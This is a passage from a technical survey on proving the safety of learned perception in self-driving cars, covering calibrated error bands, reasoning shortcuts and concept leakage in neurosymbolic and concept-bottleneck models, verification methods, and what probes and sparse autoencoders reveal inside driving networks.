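The proof is based on the rank of the new image's error among all 1,000 errors, itself included. If the new image is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the chance that it is among the ten largest is 1%.

Exchangeability, the condition that the new image is no different in kind, means that shuffling the images, including the new one, doesn't change the probability of the data. Random draws from one large collection satisfy this condition, but frames from a drive do not, because successive frames are nearly identical and the car may enter fog or a city that the collection didn't include. A car that uses the band to decide when to brake also changes which images it receives, a problem shared by tests on recordings of human drivers.

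The 99% coverage is also an average over all conditions. If one image in ten was taken at night, a band that always holds by day and holds 90% of the time at night still has 99% coverage. A team can calibrate separately for day and night, as Watson and colleagues did with their frequencies, but only for conditions it has thought of.

Even if exchangeability held perfectly, 99% coverage per frame would be a weak guarantee for a moving car. A camera running at 20 frames a second takes 1,200 frames a minute, so a 1% miss rate means 12 misses a minute, and the guarantee is the same whether they are scattered or consecutive. If they are scattered, each lasts a twentieth of a second, and a controller that averages over several frames may hardly react. If all 12 come in a row, the car drives for 0.6 seconds with a wrong distance and covers 12 metres at 20 metres a second.

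To be 99% confident of no misses in a minute of 1,200 frames, a team could lower the permitted miss rate to 0.01/1,200 per frame. Calibration at that level needs about 120,000 exchangeable images, and the band must be as wide as the largest error among them. With a band that wide, the controller may have to brake so early that the car is useless.

A better option is to calibrate on whole drives. The team records the largest error in each of 999 drives and uses the 990th smallest as the limit of the error band. The band then holds for every frame of a new drive with a probability of at least 99%, however strongly the frames depend on one another. If the team also proves that the controller is safe for any error within the band, the guarantee extends to the whole closed loop, and at least 99% of drives are safe. The drives must still be exchangeable, so the team has to record them with the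 final controller and in the conditions of later use. Even then, a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day could have 100 a day that the proof doesn't cover.

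## Experiments on networks required to use human concepts

Traffic rules refer to pedestrians and red lights, but no known formula defines these in terms of pixels. Neurosymbolic systems therefore use a neural network to map an image to named concepts chosen by the designers, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". Explicit rules that people can read then compute the decision from those concepts.

### What the rule guarantees

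Suppose the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this as their running example. They simplified it from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with labels for the correct driving action and the reasons for it. For one image, the network might report a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the system treats the two as independent, the rule gives

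P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92

and the car stops.

An engineer can prove that the system outputs "stop" whenever the network reports a pedestrian with certainty. The proof covers every possible image because the rule is a few lines of ordinary code, and it holds however inaccurate the network is. But it requires the system to apply the rule while driving. Some designs use the rule only in training, by penalizing outputs that break it, and their networks may still break it on new images.

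The proof can't show that the reports are true. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network that never reported a pedestrian would obey "if there is a pedestrian, stop". Training would normally correct a fault this crude, because the car would drive on in images where it should have stopped, but other faults leave every action correct.

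### Swapping pedestrians and red lights

Developers usually train these systems on images that people have labelled with the correct action but not with the concepts, because labelling every concept is expensive. Training adjusts the network until the rule produces the right actions. Suppose the network has learned to report a red light for every pedestrian and a pedestrian for every red light:

| Actual scene | Network reports | Rule gives | Correct action |
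|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go |
| red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop |
| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | stop |
| both | both | stop | stop |

Every action is correct, and the reported concepts satisfy the rule in every row. More images would not help, because the table already contains all four combinations. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which a system gets the right answers by attaching the wrong meanings to its concepts.

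If *c* denotes the true concepts, *ĉ* the reported ones and *r* the rule, training on actions enforces only *r*(*ĉ*) = *r*(*c*). This guarantees *ĉ* = *c* only if no two combinations of concepts lead to the same action, but here three of the four combinations lead to "stop". When the true combination is one of those three, the network can report any of them and still choose the right action, so there are 3³ = 27 ways to get every action right. Only one of these always reports the true concepts, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

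The swap is harmless as long as the rule stays the same, but it becomes dangerous if a manufacturer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If someone steps onto the road while the light is green, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The swap can also invalidate a formal proof. If a verifier uses the network's "pedestrian" output to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, the proof only shows that the car stops for red lights, because that is what the output detects.

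### When only one meaning fits

Whether a shortcut exists depends on the rules, the training examples, the training objective and the mappings that the network can learn. A standard exercise with handwritten digits shows how the training examples matter. A network receives images of two digits and learns only from their sum. Suppose its training set has two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If 5 + 5 = 10 is added, the network must read 5 correctly to get every sum right, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 does the same for 3, and therefore for 2. These two well-chosen additions remove every shortcut without requiring labels for individual digits.

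In the traffic example, the data already cover every case, so separating the concepts requires another rule. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding that a light cannot be red and green at once. If an image shows a pedestrian and a green light, the swapped network reports both a red light and a green light, which breaks the new rule.

A network can learn both the sum and the product of the two original digit pairs and still misread the digits. If it swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, it gets both sums and both products right, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. Marconato and colleagues write, incorrectly, that learning both operations leaves only the correct reading.

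Software can make such checks more reliable. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) studied mappings that give each concept value a different meaning. To exclude shortcuts, the rules must at least make it impossible to turn one valid mapping into another by swapping two values. The authors found a case where the rules meet this condition and a shortcut still exists. They also proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to confirm once found, but showing that none exists can be as hard as showing that a logic puzzle has no solution. Their repair algorithm adds rules until only the intended mapping remains.

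If the correct mapping is the only such mapping, a theorem guarantees that a network that fits unlimited data perfectly has learned the right concepts. The theorem applies to the common designs that calculate with probabilities, as in the 0.92 example. It also assumes that each image fully determines its concepts, which is reasonable for clear digits but doubtful for a pedestrian half hidden by a van in the rain.

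Marconato and colleagues describe a bound for limited data that covers networks that apply the same classifier to each object separately. If every example contains *k* objects and the rule meets a further condition, the bound on the concept error shrinks with the *k*-th root of the error in the final answers. With two objects, the answer error must fall by a factor of 100 to reduce the bound on the concept error by a factor of 10.

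### Results on digits and on driving

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) found in *Right for the Right Reasons* that very few concept labels can be enough on simple tasks. Their network converts each labelled example into a list of features and averages these lists for each concept to form a prototype. It assigns a new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. Training also enforces the rules.

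With one labelled example per concept, a standard neurosymbolic system's F1 score on the concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric shapes. The F1 score is high only when a system has few misses and few false alarms. Without such labels, a network trained on the digit task can read every pair of digits that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2, according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026).

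Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, but driving remains much harder. Marconato and colleagues compare ten strategies for avoiding shortcuts. Researchers had tested four of them on BDD-OIA, including prototypes and direct training on concept labels, and none prevented all shortcuts. The full dataset has 21 concepts and four actions, which gives about two million combinations of concepts but at most 16 combinations of actions, so the actions cannot identify the concepts. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut with concept labels would take labelled examples of all two million concept combinations.

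A developer with few concept labels can still look for signs of shortcuts by training several networks on the same actions and comparing their concepts. If the networks differ in what they classify as a pedestrian, at least one has learned a shortcut, but matching classifications don't rule shortcuts out, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

### Correcting a concept

Concept bottleneck models are trained on images that people have labeled with the concepts as well as the final answer. One network predicts the concepts from the image, and a second part, often a single layer, predicts the answer from the concepts. This second part is usually learned, whereas a neurosymbolic system is given a rule in advance.

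The design lets a person correct the model while it is in use. A radiologist who notices that it missed bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to "present", and the second part recalculates the diagnosis. This works only if the number that stands for a concept contains information about that concept alone.

A model that decides whether a car should stop might have "red light" as its only concept and be trained to get both the concept and the action right. The first part of the network could learn to output 0.1 for a clear road, 0.4 for a pedestrian without a red light, and 0.9 for a red light. Any score below 0.5 counts as "no red light", so the concept is correct in every image. The second part could learn to stop at any score above 0.3, so the action is also always correct. If a person then replaces the 0.4 with 0 because there is no red light, the car drives towards the pedestrian.

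Researchers call this leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model's score for "young" in photographs of people carried the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict "male". Leakage may not reduce accuracy, so ordinary tests can easily miss it.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. Write *H*(*y*) for the uncertainty about the answer *y*, and *I*(*c*; *y*) for the amount by which knowing the concept *c* reduces it. The leakage from the answer into a predicted concept *ĉ* is

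max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

In the red-light model, suppose all four combinations of pedestrian and red light are equally common. Knowing whether the light is red removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether to stop. The model's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure detects scores that contain information about other concepts by comparing pairs of concepts in the same way.

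Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on three artificial datasets. They then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared the result with that of a classifier trained directly on the true concepts. In the table, *λ* is the weight that training gives to getting the concepts right. "Raw scores" can take any value, while probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

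| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, *λ* = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | raw scores, *λ* = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| dSprites | raw scores, *λ* = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | raw scores, *λ* = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, *λ* = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
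| 3dshapes | probabilities, *λ* = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

The last model predicted every concept and answer correctly, but it lost most of its accuracy when it received the exact true concept values. It would have scored as high as the model above it on an accuracy test of the named outputs.

Across eight test settings, including bird photographs and images of skin lesions, more leakage was associated with a larger shortfall. For leakage from the answer, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest for the skin lesions, so the measure is an imperfect guide to the effect of corrections in medical use.

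A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.05 for leakage from the answer in an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.11 in a probabilistic version, each from a single training run. Another design scored 0.002. Its concepts carry almost no extra information, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from them.

### Remedies and their price

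The simplest remedy is to train the two parts separately and round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. This would remove the leak in the red-light model, but 0.1 and 0.4 would both become 0. The second part could then not distinguish a pedestrian from a clear road, so the car would no longer stop for pedestrians.

A milder remedy is to give the concepts more weight in training. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, this reduced leakage, but never to zero, and models trained with too much weight on the concepts learned the answers poorly. Leakage was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the second part of the model was too simple for the true relationship. They conclude that a task is unsuitable for a concept-based model if the concepts are not enough to predict the answer and nobody can add more.

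Concept embedding models instead represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves plenty of room for other information. On the bird dataset, which has 112 traits and 200 species, these models remained about as accurate when researchers removed up to 90% of the traits. That is convenient for users, but it suggests that the named traits contribute little to the answer.

### Proofs that include both the network and the rule

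A verifier can analyse the network and the rule as one function. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) convert the rule into additions, subtractions and multiplications, attach these to the network's output, and apply interval bound propagation to the combined function.

They tested this on dashcam video with two networks of six layers each. One detects red lights and stopped cars ahead, with an accuracy of 97.2%. The other decides whether to accelerate or brake, with 96.3%. The rule requires braking if there is a red light or a stopped car, and exactly one of the two actions. The probability that the networks' outputs satisfy it is

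*P* = (1 − *p*car)(1 − *p*red) · *p*accelerate + *p*brake

With probabilities of 0.8 for a car, 0.6 for a red light, 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking, *P* is 0.724. A test image counts as robust if the verifier proves that *P* stays above 0.5 for every allowed change to the pixels:

| Allowed change per colour value | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
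| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary image is about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that, so the successful proofs cover differences too small for such an image to record. The zero doesn't mean that the networks fail at 0.001, because the method's bounds are loose and it doesn't search for counterexamples. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter bounds and training for certification will allow proofs for larger changes.

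The rule itself adds little to the difficulty of verification. In a test on sums of two handwritten digits, with an allowed change of 0.001, the fast method bounded the probability of the correct sum between 0.871 and 0.982 on average. A slower method that handles the rule exactly gave average bounds of 0.871 and 0.981. The methods differed more on sums of five digits. The fast one gave bounds of 0.716 and 0.958 and proved 76.7% of sums robust, while the slower one gave 0.731 and 0.928 and proved 78.3%. The fast method took about a tenth of a second per driving image. Marabou, an exact verifier, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone, without the rule.

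The driving proof establishes only that the two networks agree with each other. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, *P* is high, even though the car is about to drive through the light.

Exact analysis is possible when the input is small. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) includes a parking example in which a network locates the vehicle and outputs one of 16 classes. The software divides the space of possible positions into 62 polygons and records the network's output for each. A dashcam image in the driving test has 230,400 colour values, far too many for this method.

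*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda, recommends proving properties of perception, planning and control separately, then combining the proofs through named concepts. The proofs would still depend on the concepts having their intended meanings.

*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025), by Hallyburton and Pajic, applies the neurosymbolic idea to vehicle perception. One way to add symbolic structure is a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, such as "pedestrian on crossing". Relations give software more to check. For example, a pedestrian on the roof of a moving car is probably a detection error. But each relation is also another learned concept that could have the wrong meaning.

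### Tying internal variables to physical quantities

The closed-loop proofs needed named state variables, such as distance and speed. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, usually represents the scene with internal variables that have no stated meaning. Some researchers try to make these variables correspond to physical quantities.

*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) requires a world model's variables to match physical quantities and to change over time according to the laws of motion. Meeting the first requirement is an ordinary training problem when exact labels are available. Because exact labels are expensive, the paper instead uses weaker information about the range or distribution of each quantity, together with known equations of motion.

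In the braking task, a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second gets one metre closer every twentieth of a second. An internal variable that stood for twice the distance would fall by two metres in that time, which would contradict the equation of motion. A variable that was always ten metres too high would still fall by one metre, so the equation can't rule out a constant error. A rough label, such as "between 25 and 30 metres", limits that error. Together, the equation and rough labels can replace many exact measurements, but they leave some error that a safety proof would have to allow for.

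The paper tests its method on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a small model car. The most reliable designs, which restricted the internal variables to a fixed set of values, predicted further ahead and recovered physical parameters better than models trained on data alone. Unlike a busy junction, all three systems have known equations and only a handful of physical quantities.

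*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) recommends using every available kind of supervision, from exact positions and speeds to intervals and limits on whole trajectories. This is sensible advice, but none of these methods produces physical meaning unless people choose the quantities and supply some evidence of their values.

### The case for partial concepts

Some researchers think the field has been too strict about leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to ignore useful evidence. A model with some leakage can still explain part of its answer and accept corrections.

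Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify bird species from only 22 traits. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unnamed outputs identified 73.3% and predicted the named traits almost as accurately. Correcting the named traits also improved the second model's answers.

The result depended on an extra training step, in which the model predicted the species after the software had replaced all its traits with the true ones. This trained the model to use the corrected values. For each species, the researcher then compared the five outputs that most influenced the answer with the five most influential traits in the model without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two copies of the model without leakage. Without the extra training step, only 2.0 matched.

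This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, and it weakens the case for eliminating leakage everywhere. But the corrections came from the dataset's labels, and a person in a moving car can't check a list of concepts twenty times a second to supply them. Another sensor could supply some corrections, for instance when a lidar detects a person that the camera network missed. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make corrections much less effective when conditions differ from those in training.

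Named concepts are more useful for finding errors after they happen. An engineer who reviews a recording can notice that the network reported a red light where the video shows a pedestrian, and can add suitable training images. A network that maps pixels to steering provides no such report to compare with the video. But someone still has to review the right recording, and nobody has a reason to look if the network swaps two concepts and every action is still correct. Ordinary neurosymbolic networks tend to be very confident even about concepts they have confused. Marconato and colleagues describe methods that make a network report low confidence in concepts that a shortcut could affect.

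Leakage is a bigger problem for proofs. If 500 unnamed outputs can influence the decision, nobody can prove that the car stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian, because the other outputs might outweigh that report. A designer could avoid this by letting the unnamed outputs add braking but never cancel it. The rule would then hold for every reported pedestrian, and the unnamed outputs might also stop the car for one that the network failed to report, but there would be more false alarms.

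## What studies of learned representations have found inside them

A network that maps pixels to braking has no distance output, but it may still compute distance internally. If it did so reliably, engineers could read the distance from inside the network and base a proof on it, without a designed interface. Researchers have found many such quantities in driving networks and robot controllers, but the evidence is usually too weak to support a proof.

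### Reading, using and always using

Three claims about a braking network are easy to confuse:

- people can read the distance from its internal numbers
- the network uses those numbers to decide how hard to brake
- it uses them correctly in every state and all conditions in which the car will drive

Researchers usually test the first with a linear probe. They run the network on thousands of images for which they know the true distance *d*, and record the list of numbers *a* that one layer produces for each image. They then choose weights *p* and a constant *c* so that

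*d̂* = *p* · *a* + *c*

is as close to *d* as possible, and check the result on new images. A complicated probe could work out the distance by itself, so they keep the probe simple and compare it with one trained on the raw input.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the distance. Suppose two internal numbers both equal the distance in every test image, but only one affects the brakes. A probe can read the other perfectly, even though changing it wouldn't affect the braking.

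An intervention tests whether the network uses the information it encodes about an obstacle's distance. The researcher adds a multiple of *p* to *a* to increase the encoded distance, then runs the later layers. If the network now brakes less, it was using that information for that image, but in fog it might rely on the brake lights of the car ahead instead. A large edit can also produce internal values that no real image would, and then the response reveals little about normal driving.

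To replace a designed interface in a proof, engineers would need something like the following for every state *s* in the safe set *R* and all weather and lighting *w* in *W*:

|*d̂* − *d*| ≤ *ε* and |*u* − *k*(*d̂*, *v*)| ≤ *η*

The first condition is a perception contract for the probe. The second requires the braking command *u* to stay within *η* of a rule *k* that engineers can analyse. If both hold, a closed-loop proof could model the network as two separate parts with small errors. Geng and colleagues showed that a proof is possible without this split, but only for scenes that a few physical quantities can describe.

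### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe finds only what researchers choose to look for, so they use sparse autoencoders to search more broadly. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders are needed in robot controllers because a network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers. Each number therefore mixes parts of several quantities, and each quantity is spread over several numbers.

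A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a collection of directions, often more than the layer has numbers. It approximates *a* as

*a* ≈ *D z*

where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* gives the strength of each. Training minimises the error of this approximation while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one thing, such as a red light.

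Once a network is trained, people name each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. If those images all show a car close ahead, "car ahead" is a reasonable name, but the feature might equally stand for slow traffic, which usually appears in the same images. Intervening on the feature can show how it affects the output, but not which name is right.

### What driving networks represent

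Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside three networks for predictions of where other vehicles would be up to four seconds later. One network imitates human drivers, one was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and the third, SMART, predicts traffic. All three receive lists of vehicles and a map instead of images, so the study concerns what happens after perception.

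The probes divided the surroundings into cells 12.5 metres square and predicted which cell a vehicle would occupy. They were more accurate when given the networks' internal activations than when given the raw input, so the networks had computed something about future positions. Networks trained on more data were also less affected by distant vehicles.

The results were worse before simulated collisions, when the probes' signal for vehicles close to the car became clearly stronger only in the last second. A car travelling at 20 metres a second needs four seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s².

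Jeon and colleagues then edited the internal representation of one vehicle, either to put it on a collision course or to correct a wrong prediction. The car's plan, as read out by a second probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is good evidence that the networks often use their predictions, but the experiment did not measure whether a car would have driven differently.

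When another test removed the surrounding vehicles, the imitation and reinforcement-learning networks left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. They had apparently come to depend on traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) examined a network that takes in the view from a front camera, the car's past motion and a route command (left, right or straight on). The network proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and picks one. Using sparse autoencoders, they found four groups of features, for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes.

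That figure is weak evidence about perception, because it comes from recovering the command and the car's speed, which the network receives as inputs. When Gagvani and colleagues varied the inputs separately, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the command and past motion without the image.

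Edited photographs provide better evidence. When the researchers changed a green light to red and left everything else the same, a few features changed sharply and the network chose to stop. They then amplified features one at a time and compared each feature's effect on braking with its response to edits that should make a car stop, such as a red light or an added pedestrian. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so one measure explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. The network clearly responds to traffic lights in some scenes, but how a feature responds to these edits poorly predicts its effect on braking.

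Editing an image can also mislead, because a network may react to the edit itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a control that compares two edits. One removes a pedestrian, and the other changes the lighting of the whole image but leaves the pedestrian in place. A network that plans around the pedestrian should change its path much more after the first edit than after the second. A separate detector found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the images after removal and in 89.9% after relighting, so the edits mostly worked as intended.

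### The right feature for the wrong reason

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two networks that score possible paths. One of them, GTRS, gives each path separate scores on criteria such as collisions, lane keeping and obeying traffic lights. Features that respond to a car ahead influenced all of these scores, including the one for traffic lights.

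Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close ahead often means a junction or a light. A network that relies on this cue could do well in ordinary traffic but worse at a red light with no car ahead. People can read out "car ahead" from the network, and the network uses it, but not only for the purpose an engineer would have intended.

Switching off three features that seemed harmful raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original network without an autoencoder. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the improvement came partly from more cautious driving. The result is still useful because it didn't require retraining the network.

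Bear Häon and colleagues made similar interventions on robots in 2025. They found directions related to speed and movement in two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, and used them to change how simulated robots and a physical arm moved. Gagvani and colleagues also cite work by Swann and colleagues (2026) in which single sparse-autoencoder features changed the path of a robot's movement.

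A manufacturer could already use such findings by comparing the distance a probe reads from the network with a radar reading during driving, and slowing the car when the two disagree. This would catch some errors, but if the network brakes in response to something other than that distance, agreement between probe and radar doesn't mean that it will brake correctly.

### Boards, streets and orbits

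Driving scenes are too complicated for anyone to write down everything a network should represent. Researchers have used simpler settings, such as games and physics problems, to test whether a network that predicts well has learned a model of the system that produced its data, often called a world model.

The classic study used Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without showing it the board. Linear probes, trained to read the positions of black and white discs from the network's activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares, but slightly more complex probes were wrong on under 2%. When the researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

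In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes on a network trained on Othello games worked almost perfectly when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white, which researchers had tried first. Similarly, an engineer who fails to find "distance" in a driving network might find "time until collision".

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the streets reduced one network's accuracy from almost 100% to 67%.

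Vafa and colleagues turned to orbits in 2025. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. Newton's law explains these paths by a force

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

between two masses at a distance *r*. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, they trained it further on a small number of examples of forces and examined how it extended them to new cases. The formula that best fitted its answers was not Newton's, and it differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

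A network can predict orbits without computing forces, because a planet's past positions are enough to continue its ellipse. The same study found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the earlier probes, because the full board may be readable from the network even though the network generalises by a coarser feature, the set of allowed next moves.

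The car's accurate braking on familiar roads is therefore weak evidence that its network has learned distance and the laws of motion. The network may have learned a shortcut that gives the same answers on those roads.

### The case for convergence on human concepts

Some researchers expect networks to develop concepts that people recognise. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* bases this expectation on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient concepts depend more on the world than on the learner. The concepts of trees and cars, for example, are useful for almost any purpose, so different learners should arrive at them. The essay also argues that the parts of a complex system must exchange information in stable formats, which people could learn to decode.

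According to one theorem, a system that always chooses the best action must retain all the information from its training data that affects that choice. A self-driving car, for example, could ignore planes in the sky but should notice heavy clouds, because rain affects grip and visibility.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the information will be in a convenient form, and real networks are not optimal. Which information is relevant also depends on the task. The orbit network retained what it needed to continue an orbit, which did not include force. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower.

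*From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) compares the features of a vision-language model with those of a network trained only on images, when both serve as the basis for a driving planner. A planner restricted to the features they shared scored 83.0, against 87.5 with all features, so the two networks had much in common. But in 187 complex scenes, the planner with only shared features did well in 33, while one that also had the vision-language model's own features did well in 86. The paper does not present these results as causal proof, but they suggest that networks represent easy scenes most similarly.

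Even strong convergence would not be enough for a safety proof. A network's concept of a pedestrian could match ours for people on pavements and crossings but leave out someone lying in the road. A proof needs a limit on such disagreements, and the convergence argument doesn't provide one.

### Shorter proofs from known mechanisms

One line of research tries to turn an understanding of a network's internals into a theorem. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with one layer and about 8,300 parameters.

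The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, and count the correct answers. This takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. It is barely feasible when the input is four numbers, and each additional number makes the set of possible inputs 64 times larger.

Gross and colleagues found that each network divides its attention among the four numbers in proportions that grow by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

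This knowledge shortens the proof. The network averages what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the most harmful of them repeated. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different values and allow for the worst effect of their order. Further shortcuts replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about what is left over:

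| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| check inputs with at most three values | 95.3% | 34 million |
| also approximate how the parts work | 70.2% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this kind, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak bound, not a false one. A better explanation gives a higher bound or a shorter proof, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations.

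The main problem is what an explanation leaves out. Suppose it omits 1,000 small contributions to the output, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3. If nobody knows how they combine, the proof has to assume they all have the same sign and add up to 10, which could easily change the answer. In a deep network, such errors also grow from layer to layer. If each of ten layers could triple them, the final error could be 59,049 times as large. Even in the one-layer networks, some cruder ways to bound the omitted contributions reduced the proved accuracy to 0.0003%.

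By June 2026, researchers had extended compact proofs to modular addition (clock arithmetic) and related operations from group theory. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers had so far done by hand, as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI systems that write mathematics may remove that bottleneck, but they would still need a nearly complete explanation of the model.

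A second difficulty is that nobody can state exactly which camera images a driving network could receive and how likely each one is, whereas Gross and colleagues could do this for their inputs. A compact proof about a driving network would therefore need a perception surrogate or some other substitute for the camera.

### Specifications in a vision-language model's concepts

Another proposal takes the vocabulary for a specification from a vision-language model. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions. It converts an image into one list of numbers, *i*, and a phrase into another, *t*. The similarity

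cos(*i*, *t*) = *i* · *t* / (‖*i*‖ ‖*t*‖)

is high when the phrase suits the image. In 2024 Ravi Mangal and colleagues used this to write requirements for image classifiers, for instance that an image classified as a truck should match "wheels" better than "ears". For a car, a requirement might be to brake whenever the image matches "a person in the road" better than "an empty road".

To check requirements about concepts on a classifier separate from CLIP, researchers learned a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's. A verifier could then search a region of feature space for violations without reasoning about pixels. This lets engineers write down requirements that no formula over pixels can express, and nobody has to label the concepts by hand.

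The proof assumes that CLIP's similarities reflect what is in the scene, that the linear map preserves them, and that the region contains the features that real images produce. The first assumption sometimes fails. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label that read "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Roads are full of written words, on signs, lorries and bus shelters, so engineers would need evidence about CLIP's own errors before using it as the standard for another network.

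### How far the tools can be trusted

Sparse autoencoders are less stable than researchers hoped. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several on the same language model and data with different random starting values, and in one case only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. If "pedestrian" appears as a single feature in one run and as three overlapping features in the next, it is hard to say which of them a specification should refer to.

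Autoencoders also omit part of the network's calculation. One autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard tried on GTRS reproduced 98.1% of the variation in the network's internal numbers, but replacing those numbers with its copy reduced the driving score from 0.524 to 0.418. Another reproduced 99.2% and raised the score to 0.552. Small errors in the copy can evidently either lower or raise the driving score.

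There is some evidence that the features are useful, though their advantage is small. Gagvani and colleagues trained a small add-on to correct their planner's choice of path. It reduced the average position error by 3.44% when given sparse features, and by four-fifths as much when given the network's original numbers.

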